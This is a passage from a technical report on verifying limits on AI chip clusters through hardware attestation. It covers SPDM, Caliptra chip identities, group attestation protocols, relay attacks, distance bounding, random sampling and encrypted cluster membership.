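7. GET_MEASUREMENTS: the requester asks for hashes of the responder's firmware and configuration.

The signature in step 6 covers the earlier messages as well as the nonce. If someone on the connection altered step 3 to force a weaker algorithm, the two devices would have different records of the exchange and the signature check would fail. Checking the signature requires a hash of the whole exchange. Cameron, an engineer at Huawei, therefore wrote SPDM code for the Linux kernel that stores the early messages until the devices have agreed on a hash algorithm.

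The SPDM definitions in the source code of QEMU, a program that emulates computers, set a 32-byte nonce and allow up to eight certificate slots. A chip could therefore hold its maker's certificate in one slot and a regulator's in another. Caliptra also lets an authority chosen by the owner certify a chip's existing public keys. Separate certificates would help if the governments involved did not all trust the same maker.

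A device that "supports SPDM" may still have no way to prove its identity. According to OpenPRoT, an open-source project for root-of-trust firmware, the protocol requires only four commands. Three are the opening steps above, and the fourth lets a requester come back for an answer that was not ready. The commands for certificates, challenges and measurements are optional. OpenPRoT makes them compulsory for its own devices, and a pod rule would have to do the same.

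Versions can also be incompatible. OpenPRoT requires version 1.2 or later, while NVIDIA (2025) documents version 1.1 for its networking devices. An OpenPRoT device that supported nothing older than 1.2 would fail at the first step with a device that supported only 1.1.

Slides from the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference describe SPDM exchanges over PCIe and other connections. In one arrangement, the operating system acts as requester. This suits an owner who wants to detect counterfeit parts, but a pod's owner controls the operating system and could make it report any result. The requester should instead be a remote verifier or another chip in the pod. SPDM supports mutual authentication, so two chips can check each other before exchanging data.

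### What NVIDIA, AMD and Google document

NVIDIA has the most extensive public documentation of a working system. Its H100 returns a signed report with a certificate chain, as described earlier. Its networking devices support all seven SPDM steps and can sign their measurements, so a verifier can check them in much the same way as the GPUs. They use SHA-384 hashes and signatures based on a 384-bit elliptic curve.

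The newer Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected environment in the host's main processor for memory isolation and code verification, according to Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states. A verifier that relies on those features has to trust the processor's maker as well as NVIDIA.

The clearest public commitments from AMD and Google concern Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance lists it as a "committed intercept" (a feature planned for upcoming products) in AMD's server chips and in the cloud chips that Google and Microsoft design themselves. AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contributed to the specification. These commitments cover families of products, so they do not show that a particular AMD GPU or Google TPU already in service has a Caliptra identity. A verifier would have to confirm that each chip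 model has one before accepting it into a pod.

Google's position differs from NVIDIA's because Google both designs and operates TPUs. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) notes that collusion is less likely when the chip maker and the cloud operator are separate companies, and that more cloud companies now make their own chips. If Google had to prove which TPUs were in a pod, it would be relying on a maker's certificate that it had issued itself.

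### One judgement from different kinds of evidence

SPDM standardises how devices exchange messages, but the contents still vary by maker. Each maker has its own root key, firmware hashes and way of reporting debug settings.

A verifier could write a separate translator for each maker. The translator would check the signatures and turn the results into a common record, to which the verifier could apply a single policy. For a pod, the record might look like this:

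| Field | What the verifier requires |
|---|---|
| Maker | The certificate chain ends at an accepted root key and the maker has not revoked it |
| Identity | The public key is on the permitted-chip list |
| Type | The certified model matches the one on the list |
| Freshness | The signed answer contains the current nonce |
| Firmware | Every hash matches an approved version |
| Debugging | Locked |

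Reference hashes are the easiest part to standardise. NVIDIA already publishes the expected firmware hashes for its networking devices in CoRIM, a shared machine-readable format. But a matching hash is useful only if someone has examined the firmware behind it. Trusted Computing Group warns that an unexplained hash gives customers no real protection when a state can compel a cloud company to install compromised software. It recommends independent audits, whose cost many customers can share, and public copies of the software with a log that prevents anyone from secretly changing them.

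The list also needs a rule about which key identifies a chip. A Caliptra chip has both a factory identity and an owner identity, and an authority could certify either. If the list accepted both identities, one chip could fill two entries while another chip worked elsewhere. A package with two dies raises a similar problem if each die has its own key. The enrolment record should link all the keys in a package to one entry.

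Switches and network cards need their own entries on a pod's list, since they determine which chips can communicate. Caliptra's designers intend it for network cards, storage drives and power supplies as well as processors. A pod with 64 AI chips, eight network cards and four switches would have 76 identities on its list, of which 64 would count towards the limit. If one switch failed its check, the verifier could still confirm 64 AI chips but would not know whether the switch was running firmware that opened a forbidden connection.

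A common record can hide large differences in security. One maker might generate secrets inside the chip and shield its fuses, while another copies secrets in from a factory computer. Both chips could pass every check in the policy, and an owner who wanted to cheat would buy the weaker one. The policy therefore needs minimum requirements for each maker's hardware and factory procedures.

False alarms can also be expensive. The Trusted Computing Group notes that large AI systems have almost no spare capacity, and that one bad attestation signal can lead to hardware worth millions of dollars being wrongly condemned. If a software fault made one in a thousand genuine chips fail each check, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about ten false alarms per round. The verifier should respond to a missing answer by repeating the check or sending an inspector, and treat a valid signature from an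 unlisted chip much more seriously.

### Older chips without a usable key

Some chips have no key of their own, or have one that outsiders cannot use, but a trusted device placed beside them can attest for them. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for cloud customers. Devices that can attest for themselves do so, and the rest sit behind a "security controller", a hardened machine that handles all their communication and attests on their behalf. In simulations, one controller supported 912 devices running AI models at full bandwidth, and the whole system slowed real data-centre workloads by 0.42 to 8 per cent.

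The controller can prove its own identity cryptographically, but it relies on the wiring to identify an older GPU. An owner might swap the GPU for another of the same model, or connect two GPUs directly so that their traffic bypasses the controller. To guard against direct connections, Dhar and colleagues place the older devices inside a secure physical perimeter. They also assume that manufacturers are honest and that verifiers have an up-to-date list of revoked devices. For a pod, this scheme gives weaker proof of identity than a key in the silicon, because the verifier identifies a position behind the controller and relies on the perimeter to keep the same chip there.

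Petrie and Aarne discuss adding a security processor to existing accelerators, for example in a spare PCIe slot or in place of the network card. This would be quicker than waiting for new chips, but an attacker could more easily separate the added processor from the accelerator.

The alternative is to wait until old chips become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to add security hardware to all leading designs. Based on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time makers began work. A pod agreement signed before then would have to cover chips with and without the new hardware.

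### Does one valid key mean one chip?

CHIPS Alliance lists four properties of an ideal factory identity. Nobody can change it after manufacture, copy it to a second chip, or extract its private key, and no other kind of device can imitate it. Caliptra 1.0 did not fully guarantee these properties on its own. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of certificate requests, but makers still have to secure their factories.

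Copied keys can hide chips from the count. If an owner has 64 listed chips and 64 unlisted ones with copies of the same keys, the verifier counts 64 whichever set answers its challenges. A compromised factory machine could burn the same key into two chips, or an attacker could extract the key later. Ordinary software could also use an extracted key to answer for a chip that the owner had moved, without needing a second chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this as the main security problem for chips that report their own location.

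The first defence is to generate each secret inside its chip, so that no factory machine needs a copy. A registry can reject a second enrolment of the same key and raise an alarm if one key appears in two pods, but it cannot detect a copy that its owner keeps hidden. Creating an owner identity under an inspector's supervision would help against secrets stolen before delivery, because the thief would lack the number added at installation. None of these measures stops an owner who later extracts the finished key from the chip.

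Commercial products give limited protection against such an owner. In 2025, security researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could undermine commercial attestation. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of AI accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to withstand. Caliptra's specification also excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package. O'Gara and colleagues similarly conclude that the physical security of protected environments in current processors does not address an untrusted operator who isn't subject to inspections. In a pod scheme, a valid signature is therefore reliable only with separate evidence that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

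A chip diverted before enrolment has no certificate, so attestation can't detect it and it never appears in the count. If it can run without a certificate, its owner can use it like any other chip. To find it, the verifier has to compare production with enrolment. For example, if a packaging plant produces 10,000 chips, the maker enrols 9,700, and the plant destroys 240 that failed testing, 60 chips are missing. The maker could also ship chips locked, so that they run only after enrolment. Petrie and Aarne point out that building the security processor into the main chip helps, because a thief can then no longer divert the accelerator before someone adds the security processor.

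Someone inside the factory could also enrol a key that belongs to no chip. CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker between the chip and the signing system could substitute a different certificate request. The maker would then certify a key held in software, and the owner could present that key as a real chip while using the genuine chip elsewhere. To prevent this, the signing system has to confirm that each request came from a particular chip on the production line, and the maker has to check that every certificate matches a finished chip and every finished chip matches a certificate.

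A dishonest maker could carry out all these frauds itself, and every signature would still be valid. It could keep copies of the secrets, certify keys that belong to no chip, sell unrecorded chips to a favoured customer, or release firmware with a hidden weakness and approve its hash.

Outside experts can limit this power by checking the design and witnessing production. An open design such as Caliptra lets them inspect the logic that creates and protects the secret. They could then take chips at random from the production line and check that the silicon matches the published design, although this would probably destroy the samples. Inspectors at the factory could compare the number of finished chips with the number of certificates, and a public log would prevent the maker from adding certificates unnoticed. A scheme could also require several governments to approve each key before it is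 added to a pod's list, but their approval would add little assurance if they had only the maker's word that a chip held the key.

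## Proving that every listed chip is present

A single attestation shows that the holder of one key answered one challenge. To check a pod, the verifier needs an answer from every chip on the permitted-chip list, and evidence that the chips answered from the same place at about the same time. A successful check shows that all the listed chips are present, but not whether the pod contains others, because the verifier challenged only the chips on the list.

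### One challenge, 72 answers

Suppose list 5 names the 72 chips of a pod by their public keys. A check could go as follows:

1. The verifier generates one nonce and sends it to the pod with the number of the list.
2. Each chip authenticates every chip it can reach over the pod's fast links, using a protocol such as SPDM.
3. Each chip signs a message containing the nonce, the list number, its firmware measurements and the identities of the neighbours it has just authenticated.
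4. The verifier checks the 72 signatures and certificate chains, and confirms that each key on the list answered exactly once.
5. The verifier compares the neighbour reports with each other.

If switches connect all 72 chips to one another, each chip should report 71 neighbours. That makes 5,112 reports, two for each of the 2,556 pairs, so the verifier can check every connection from both ends.

The verifier needs the neighbour reports because a chip can sign a nonce from anywhere. Suppose the owner moves chip 17 to another building and puts an unlisted chip in its slot. Chip 17 can still sign the nonce, so a verifier that only counted signatures would count 72. But chip 17 now has no neighbours to report, and the other 71 chips report either an unlisted chip or no chip in its slot. To hide the swap, the owner would have to alter the firmware of all 71 chips or forward their authentication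 messages to chip 17.

### How much data and time this takes

The amount of data is small. The estimate below uses 48-byte SHA-384 hashes and 96-byte signatures from a 384-bit elliptic curve. The number of firmware hashes, 64, and the size of the certificate chain are assumptions.

| Part of one chip's answer | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Nonce | 32 |
| The chip's own identity | 48 |
| Identities of 71 neighbours | 3,408 |
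| 64 firmware hashes | 3,072 |
| Signature | 96 |
| Certificate chain | 5,000 |
| Total | 11,656 |

Seventy-two such answers come to about 0.84 megabytes, which a one-gigabit connection carries in 7 milliseconds. The owner could shrink them further by having each chip sign a single hash of the sorted member list instead of 71 identities. This works because every chip in a complete pod finds the same 72 members, counting itself. But the verifier could not tell from a wrong hash which chip was missing.

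Computation takes longer than transmission. 72 chips working in parallel finish in 0.15 seconds if they have already authenticated their neighbours, each takes 100 milliseconds to sign its answer, and messages take 50 milliseconds to travel there and back. A host that asked them one by one would need more than 7 seconds. The verifier then checks one signature on each chip's answer and three on its certificates, which adds 0.3 seconds at one millisecond per signature. Real hardware may be much slower, but even at five seconds per chip, asking all 72 in turn would take six minutes.

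### Composite attestation

Birkholz and colleagues define a composite device as one whose trustworthiness depends on appraising all of its components. Their example is a large network router with several slots. Each slot produces its own evidence, and one slot, the "lead attester", collects the evidence from the others and sends it all to the verifier. In an AI rack, a host processor or management controller could be the lead attester for the GPUs and switches.

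An IETF draft on composite attesters explains why the lead attester should not vouch for the other components by itself. Modern connections such as PCIe and InfiniBand work like small networks, and the firmware at each end can be changed. A compromised component can therefore send the lead attester the expected data. It is safer for each component to sign its own evidence with its own key.

In a pod, the lead attester belongs to the party under suspicion. If it checks the chips' signed answers itself and reports only that all 72 chips are present, the verifier has to trust that report. A pod rule should therefore require the lead attester to forward the original answers, which it could withhold but not forge. Its signature on the whole bundle is still useful as a record of which answers it collected together.

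*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that would make a summary more trustworthy. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold an AI chip and a "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and everything outside. Several AI chips could share one enclosure and one guarantee processor, so a pod might need only a few signatures. These processors could also combine detailed claims from many devices into one general claim, so a verifier might learn that a pod matched its list without learning how the owner had wired it. However, an attacker who opened an enclosure could falsify the summary for every chip inside.

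### Collective attestation with SEDA and SANA

Researchers who work on large groups of small devices, such as sensors, have developed protocols that avoid sending every answer to the verifier. The first was SEDA (Scalable Embedded Device Attestation). The verifier contacts one device, and the request spreads from neighbour to neighbour through the whole group, along paths that form a tree. On the way back, devices check their neighbours and combine the results hop by hop. *SEDAT* (2021), a paper on a related attestation system, reports that SEDA lets a central verifier assess a million devices in seconds.

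The tree allows this speed because all the devices on a level can work at once, so the total time depends on the number of levels. If each device passes the request to two others, 20 levels are enough for just over a million devices.

SEDA makes strong assumptions in return. According to *PADS* (2018), which proposes a protocol for moving devices, SEDA requires every device to stay connected throughout the check. *slimIoT* (2018), a paper on attesting small networked devices, adds that SEDA and several of its successors consider only attacks on software. A pod's owner can also attack the hardware. A device just below the top of a binary tree reports on about half the group, so an owner who extracted its key could fake results for thousands of chips.

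SANA reduces this dependence on the devices in the middle. Each device signs its own result, and untrusted devices can combine the signatures on the way up but can't forge them. Anyone can check the combined signature. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) explains that the combined signature is shorter than the separate signatures together, even when the devices sign different messages.

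*PADS* says SANA limits the damage from hardware attacks, while *slimIoT* lists it among the protocols that assume an attacker who uses only software. Both descriptions may be fair, because an attacker who opens one device can lie about that device but cannot sign for the others.

| | SEDA | SANA |
|---|---|---|
| How it combines results | Neighbours check each other and merge their findings | Devices sign their own results and others merge the signatures |
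| Main assumption | Attackers change software only, and every device has trusted hardware | Each device protects its own key, and all stay connected |
| Reported cost | Seconds for a million devices | Cheap for the verifier, heavy for weak devices |
| Main weakness | One captured device can misreport those below it | Floods of false signatures can keep devices busy |

SANA's overhead comes from public-key cryptography, which is demanding for a sensor but not for a data-centre GPU with a security processor. The flooding attack also matters less in a pod, because the owner can already stop any chip from responding by switching it off.

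For counting AI chips, the bigger problem is that a combined result may not identify individual chips. *ERASMUS* (2017), a paper on devices that measure themselves, describes group checks whose results range from a yes or no for the whole group to the state of each device and a map of the connections. A pod verifier needs the detailed version, because "71 of 72 passed" doesn't show which chip to look for. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, lists identifying the faulty device in a group as an unsolved problem.

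AI chips are few enough and well connected enough for the verifier to collect every response. If each response is 11,656 bytes, 10,000 chips would produce 117 megabytes, which would take about one second to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link. A tree is more useful for distributing the challenge across a site than for compressing the responses.

### Answers from the wrong place, list or time

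A complete set of valid signatures does not guarantee that every listed chip is present. In a June 2026 talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) included relay and substitution attacks among the challenges of attesting racks. They described the task as binding separate components into trusted subsystems.

In a relay attack, the unlisted chip in slot 17 forwards each challenge to the real chip 17 in another building and returns its answer. The neighbour reports look correct because the other 71 chips have authenticated chip 17's key. Encrypted links make the attack much less useful to the owner. If authentication also sets the link's encryption key, only the real chip 17 can read the data that follows, so the unlisted chip cannot join the computation. For chips that lack encryption hardware, O'Gara and colleagues suggest occasional random authentication challenges, but they expect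 this to be less secure. An unlisted chip could forward the challenges and handle the ordinary traffic itself.

An owner might also enter one chip on two lists. If chip 17 belongs to pod A and the owner registers it again for pod B, it can answer both verifiers within a second, even if they challenge the pods at the same moment. Each count then matches its list, although the two pods together are one chip short. A key registry reveals the duplicate only if all the verifiers share it. Each answer should also contain the list number, so that the owner can't present an answer meant for pod A as one for pod B.

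If the verifier challenges the chips one at a time over a week, an owner could keep only 60 of the 72 chips in the pod, use the other 12 elsewhere, and return each one before its turn. All 72 would answer without ever having been in the pod together. Challenging all the chips at once prevents this if the deadline for answering is shorter than the time needed to install a chip. The verifier should challenge all of an owner's pods at the same time and without warning.

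Such a deadline has to be fairly short, because NVIDIA designed its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack so that technicians can replace trays without interrupting work, and the rack can keep running while only partly filled. A deadline of seconds would be safe and, by the estimates above, practical.

*ERASMUS* proposes that devices too busy to answer on demand measure themselves on a schedule and store the results for later collection. This would avoid interrupting a training run, but a stored measurement is weaker evidence that a chip is present than an answer to a fresh challenge.

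### Grouping proofs

In 2004, the cryptographer Ari Juels studied the similar problem of proving that a reader had scanned two RFID tags together, such as the tags on a medicine bottle and its leaflet. RFID tags are small radio labels that shops and warehouses attach to goods. In his "yoking proof", the first tag produces a code, the second tag computes another code from it, and the first tag computes a final code from that. The first tag stops if the exchange takes too long. A verifier who was not present can check the result later. Other researchers extended the idea to larger groups of tags, calling it a "grouping proof".

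A pod could use signatures in the same way:

*s*₁ = Sign(*sk*₁, *n*)

*s*₂ = Sign(*sk*₂, *s*₁)

and so on up to *s*₇₂, after which chip 1 closes the ring by signing *s*₇₂. Chip 2 cannot sign before chip 1 has finished, and chip 1 cannot close the ring until every other chip has taken part. If chip 1 enforces a time limit, all 72 must have answered within it. At 100 milliseconds per signature, the ring takes 7.3 seconds.

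A verifier with a live connection gains little from a grouping proof, since a simultaneous challenge is faster and still works if one chip fails. A grouping proof suits an isolated site that stores its records for an inspector better. The nonce should then include something unpredictable, such as that day's output from a public random-number service, so that the owner could not have prepared the proof earlier. Neither method shows where the chips were, because an owner can relay a signature to another building well within seven seconds.

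### Distance bounding

A relay adds delay, which a verifier can measure. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond. Suppose a reply arrives a time *T* after the challenge left, and the chip needs at least time *p* to produce it. The chip's distance *d* then satisfies

*d* ≤ *c* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. The division by two accounts for the journey in both directions.

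| Time left after subtracting *p* | Greatest possible distance |
|---|---|
| 100 nanoseconds | 15 metres |
| 1 microsecond | 150 metres |
| 10 microseconds | 1.5 kilometres |
| 1 millisecond | 150 kilometres |

Ordinary signatures are too slow for this. If signing takes about 100 milliseconds and varies by one millisecond, the verifier cannot tell a chip in the rack from one 150 kilometres away. Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a solution in 1993, which separates the timing from the signing:

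1. The chip chooses a series of secret random bits and sends the verifier a commitment to them, such as a hash, that fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The verifier sends one random bit. The chip immediately returns the same bit if its next secret bit is 0, or the opposite bit if it is 1. The verifier times the reply, and they repeat this for each secret bit.
3. The chip reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange.

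A relay beside the verifier cannot wait for the distant chip's reply, so it has to guess each one and is right half the time. Its chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576. It could send the real chip guessed challenges beforehand, but any wrong guess would appear in the signed record.

The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. If the verifier sets *p* too high, however, the chip can seem closer than it is. For example, if the verifier assumes that the chip needs two microseconds and the owner makes it answer in one, the chip can be up to 150 metres farther away than the verifier calculates. The cautious choice is to set *p* to the shortest time the circuit could take, or to zero.

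The timing device also has to be close to the pod. O'Gara and colleagues describe methods that estimate a chip's location from its reply times to several "landmark" servers at known places. Internet routes are indirect and congestion varies, so these estimates are far too coarse to tell one building from the next. An inspector could bring a timing device into the hall, or the chips could time each other over the pod's own links. Relaying messages by fibre to a chip in a building one kilometre away would add about 10 microseconds to each exchange, which is easy to detect when the chips should be only a few metres apart. Each chip would need a small circuit that replies without going through the driver or host computer, whose delays are much longer and less regular.

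### Checking a random sample

Some checks take too much work to perform on every chip, especially if an inspector has to open a rack or connect a timing device. *slimIoT* describes a protocol called WISE that reduces communication by attesting only some of the devices in a group, with an adjustable level of security. An inspector can use basic probability to calculate how likely such a sample is to reveal missing chips.

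If a list has *N* chips, *k* of them are missing, and the verifier checks *m* at random, the probability of finding at least one missing chip is

P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*)

As in the formula for matching PUF readings, C counts the possible selections, so the fraction is the proportion of possible samples that happen to contain no missing chips. For 10,000 listed chips and a sample of 300, the results are:

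| Missing chips | Probability of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 200 | 99.8% |

A sample of 300 is likely to catch a large diversion but miss a small one. To detect a diversion of ten chips with 95 per cent probability, the verifier would have to check almost 2,600 chips. If 100 chips stay missing, a second independent sample of 300 raises the probability of detection from 95 to 99.8 per cent.

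The formula assumes that a missing chip always fails the check, and that the owner can't predict the sample or fill the gaps before the inspector arrives. If the owner can relay answers and the verifier detects only half of the relays, the probability of discovering 100 missing chips falls from 95 to about 78 per cent. A chip that doesn't answer may also be broken rather than missing. The owner should have to declare broken chips before the draw, because otherwise it could explain any absence by claiming that the chip had just failed.

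A verifier can challenge all 10,000 chips electronically and collect their responses in seconds or minutes, so sampling is hardly necessary for this step. A sensible inspection would challenge every chip electronically and use a sample to establish where the chips physically are.

### What current servers and racks attest

NVIDIA already attests groups of chips. On an eight-GPU H100 server, it does this in a mode called Protected PCIe. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a verification tool first counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each has the right security settings. It then attests the GPUs and, if they pass, the switches. Finally, it checks the topology, meaning whether the devices have secure connections in the expected configuration, and sets the GPUs to a "ready" state.

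NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a successful run with eight GPUs and four switches. The tool generates one nonce for the GPUs and a separate one for the switches. For a pod verifier, it would be better to derive both nonces from a single challenge, which would tie the two sets of answers to the same check. The tool also gets the device count from the server itself, and its policy files are not configurable. Comparing the GPUs with a list of permitted chips would therefore need extra software.

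NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier* explains that Protected PCIe mode treats NVLink as trusted and sends data over it unencrypted, because encryption would slow some workloads. That is reasonable for a cloud customer who believes nobody will tap the links inside a server, but in a pod scheme it removes the protection that encryption gives against a relay.

NVIDIA also requires customers who use its confidential containers to put every GPU on a host into the protected mode and assign them all to one virtual machine, and it does not support protecting only some of them. An attestation from such a machine should therefore cover the whole server, but an owner who wants to cheat need not use a supported configuration.

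The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends this protection to a rack. According to NVIDIA, its 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and the links between them form one security domain. The rack encrypts traffic between GPUs, between GPUs and main processors, and over PCIe. NVIDIA says customers can verify the main processors, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload against reference measurements it supplies. Customers can do this through NVIDIA's cloud service, with cached results, or on a site with no outside connection.

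This is the closest commercial equivalent to a pod attestation, but the verifier would still have to compare each chip's identity with the list of permitted chips, as it would for a single GPU. Cached results also cannot show that a chip is present now. Nertney and Gilson say it is a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system. They also complain that implementations are inconsistent and that the standards for attestation policies have gaps.

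Combining several companies' services can cause delays. Intel offers a composite attestation for machines with its own processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Its service checks the processor's evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel returns no result, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. A verifier with a short deadline should therefore record when the raw evidence arrives and appraise it afterwards.

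Some of the evidence can bypass the host computer. NVIDIA documents how to request signed measurements, with a nonce, through a switch tray's management controller. This gives a verifier a second route to the switches, although the owner still runs the management network.

NVIDIA also sells Fleet Intelligence, a service for whole fleets that combines an inventory of GPUs with attestation. A software agent on each host reports to a cloud service. An owner who wanted to hide a machine could simply not install the agent on it.

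## Proving that no other chip is connected

A chip can prove that it is present by signing a fresh challenge, but these signatures can't prove that no other chip is connected. Suppose a pod's list names 64 chips and the owner has secretly wired in a 65th. The verifier receives 64 valid signatures, just as it would without the extra chip. It can't challenge the extra chip because it doesn't know that chip's key. Reports from neighbouring chips help only if the extra chip identifies itself to them, and the owner can prevent that.

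In symbols, let *L* be the set of listed chips and *C* the set of chips that are actually connected. Signatures from every listed chip show that

*L* ⊆ *C*

which means that every listed chip is connected. An upper limit needs the converse,

*C* ⊆ *L*

which means that every connected chip is on the list. More signatures from listed chips cannot establish this.

However, the extra chip can only contribute to the pod's work by exchanging data with the other chips, so the verifier can look for evidence about the links between them. One approach is to have the listed chips exchange readable data only with each other. Another is to control or monitor every cable that leaves the pod.

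Neither approach finds chips that have no link to the pod. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the goal of accounting for all use of the data centres a verifier knows about from the goal of making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Controlling a pod's links serves only the first goal.

### Fixed sets, adjustable caps and the ring problem

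In a fixed set, each chip accepts data only from the chips authorised for its pod. Under the looser, adjustable cap that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip would check the cryptographic identity of any chip that tried to connect, and would accept new chips until it reached a limit set by a regulator or another trusted party. It would check the limit periodically and reduce its communication if the limit had fallen.

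O'Gara and colleagues first describe the cap as a limit on the total number of interconnected chips, and later as a limit on how many chips each chip may communicate with. Only the first limits the size of a cluster.

Limiting how many partners each chip has does not limit how many chips are connected. In a ring, each chip connects to the next and the last connects back to the first. Every chip has exactly two partners whether the ring contains 64 chips or 10,000, so a rule of "at most two partners per chip" permits both.

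A ring is also a practical arrangement for training. In a common form of all-reduce, the operation that combines results from all the chips, each chip divides its data into *n* parts, where *n* is the number of chips. The parts travel round the ring once so that the chips can add them up, and once more so that every chip receives the totals. If each chip starts with an amount of data *D*, the amount that it sends is

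2 × *D* × (*n* − 1) / *n*

| Chips in the ring | Partners per chip | Data each chip sends | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 1.97 × *D* | 126 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.998 × *D* | 1,998 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1.9998 × *D* | 19,998 |

A larger ring needs more steps, which adds delay, but the load on each link hardly changes. A limit on partners would therefore make a large cluster somewhat slower, but it wouldn't prevent someone from building one.

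Limiting a cluster's size requires closed membership, which means that every chip on a shared list connects only to other chips on that list. Data that starts at one of these chips can then never reach a chip outside the list, however many hops it makes, so the cluster can't be larger than the list.

All the chips in a pod must hold the same list, and no chip may appear on the lists of two pods. Otherwise, even if no list had more than two entries, the chips could form an indefinitely long chain, in which chip 1 accepts only chip 2, chip 2 accepts chips 1 and 3, chip 3 accepts chips 2 and 4, and so on.

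An adjustable cap needs a list too. To raise a pod's limit from 64 chips to 128, the authority would sign a new list of 128 identities. The signature stops an owner from forging a higher limit, but the owner controls the network and could block a message that lowers it. One remedy is to give each authorisation an expiry date, so that a chip that receives no new authorisation falls back to a smaller limit. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether such remote adjustments can be secure against even moderately well-funded attackers.

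### Why the network cannot report its own size

Getting the count from the network would be simpler but unreliable, because each network card or switch detects only its direct neighbours. A switch might report 16 occupied ports, for example, when one of the 16 cables leads to a second switch with another 15 chips behind it. If the second switch belongs to the owner and isn't on any list, it need not report anything.

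Management software provides more complete information. O'Gara and colleagues list three NVIDIA products that give operators details about a cluster: NCCL, which training programs use for communication between GPUs; UFM, which manages the network; and DCGM, which manages the GPUs. These products would be the easiest way for a cooperative owner to document a pod's layout.

This software runs on the owner's computers, so a dishonest owner could delete the 65th chip from the report before sending it. The verifier could ask for signed software, but that software would still depend on information from the surrounding machines. O'Gara and colleagues add that data centres combine equipment from different suppliers, in different layouts and with different management tools, so one mandatory program might not work everywhere.

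The software is still useful as a declaration. If the owner submits the layout in advance, an inspector can compare it with the cabling, and the chips can be made to reject any connection that isn't in the layout.

### Encrypted cluster formation in a 64-chip pod

Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol that works in this way. Each AI chip has its own guarantee processor to control the data going in and out. The protocol uses the chips' public and private keys to distribute session keys, which are temporary secret keys for fast encryption. For a pod of 64 chips that all communicate with one another, the seven steps would be as follows:

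1. The owner declares which devices will send data to which others, giving a unique identity for each. With 64 chips there are 64 × 63 = 4,032 sender-and-receiver pairs.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the 63 chips to which it will send data.
3. It obtains the public keys of those 63 chips. It can ask an external governance system, which returns the keys with an approval certificate, or look them up in a table stored locally.
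4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key separately with each of the 63 public keys and sends each chip its own copy.
6. Each receiver decrypts the session keys from the other 63 chips. It can also check that it has approval to communicate with them.
7. It loads the approved keys into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

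How the protocol would stop a 65th chip depends on whether the owner declares it. If the owner includes the chip in the declaration, the external system should refuse approval at step 3. If the owner leaves it out and plugs it into a switch, no member encrypts a session key for it at step 5, so it receives only data it can't read. The members also have no approved key for its messages at step 7, so they reject whatever it sends.

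A pod rule would have to make the protocol stricter in two places. The local table in step 3 would typically come from the chip maker and could list every genuine chip the maker has sold, including chip 65. For a pod, the table must contain only the permitted chips. The approval check in step 6 is optional in Petrie and Aarne's version, but a pod would need it every time. Because the members' public keys are not secret, chip 65 could use them to encrypt a session key of its own and send it to all 64 members. The members must reject any session key that lacks a valid signature from a listed chip.

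With these changes, each chip can give the verifier a signed statement that it runs the approved firmware, encrypts everything it sends, and has given its session key only to the other 63 chips on the list. If all 64 statements are true, no other chip can take part in the pod's encrypted communication. If even one were false, that conclusion would no longer follow, whereas in an ordinary count a false statement from one chip affects only that chip's entry.

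#### An external system or a local table

The external system in step 3 would give a regulator more control, because it could attach a bandwidth or time limit to each approval and would receive a record of every cluster before work began. It could also reduce the use of slow public-key cryptography in very large clusters. But a pod that depended on the system could not form while it was unavailable, and a foreign government that ran the system could block a rival's chips.

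A local table works without an outside connection, but its users have to trust whoever compiles it. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the manufacture of the security hardware should publish its own table, so that third parties can check that the tables agree. A false entry would then go undetected only if every party publishing a table cooperated or was deceived.

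#### Switches that do arithmetic

Encryption causes a problem for switches that process data. NVIDIA's SHARP technology lets a switch add up results from several chips and forward only the sum, which reduces traffic. A switch can't usefully add numbers encrypted in this way, so it would have to join the encrypted group, with its own guarantee processor, to decrypt the data, add it, and encrypt the result again.

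A switch that only forwards packets needs no key, so the owner could replace it or plug extra chips into it without giving those chips access to the data. But a SHARP switch could read data from many chips, so the verifier would have to check its hardware and firmware as carefully as those of the AI chips.

### What it costs to encrypt every link

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100 using AES-GCM, a standard encryption method that also adds an authentication tag, a short code that reveals forgery or alteration. They assume about 50 operations per byte for the encryption and half as many again for the tag, or 75 in total. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers. For NVLink, the share of this capacity is therefore

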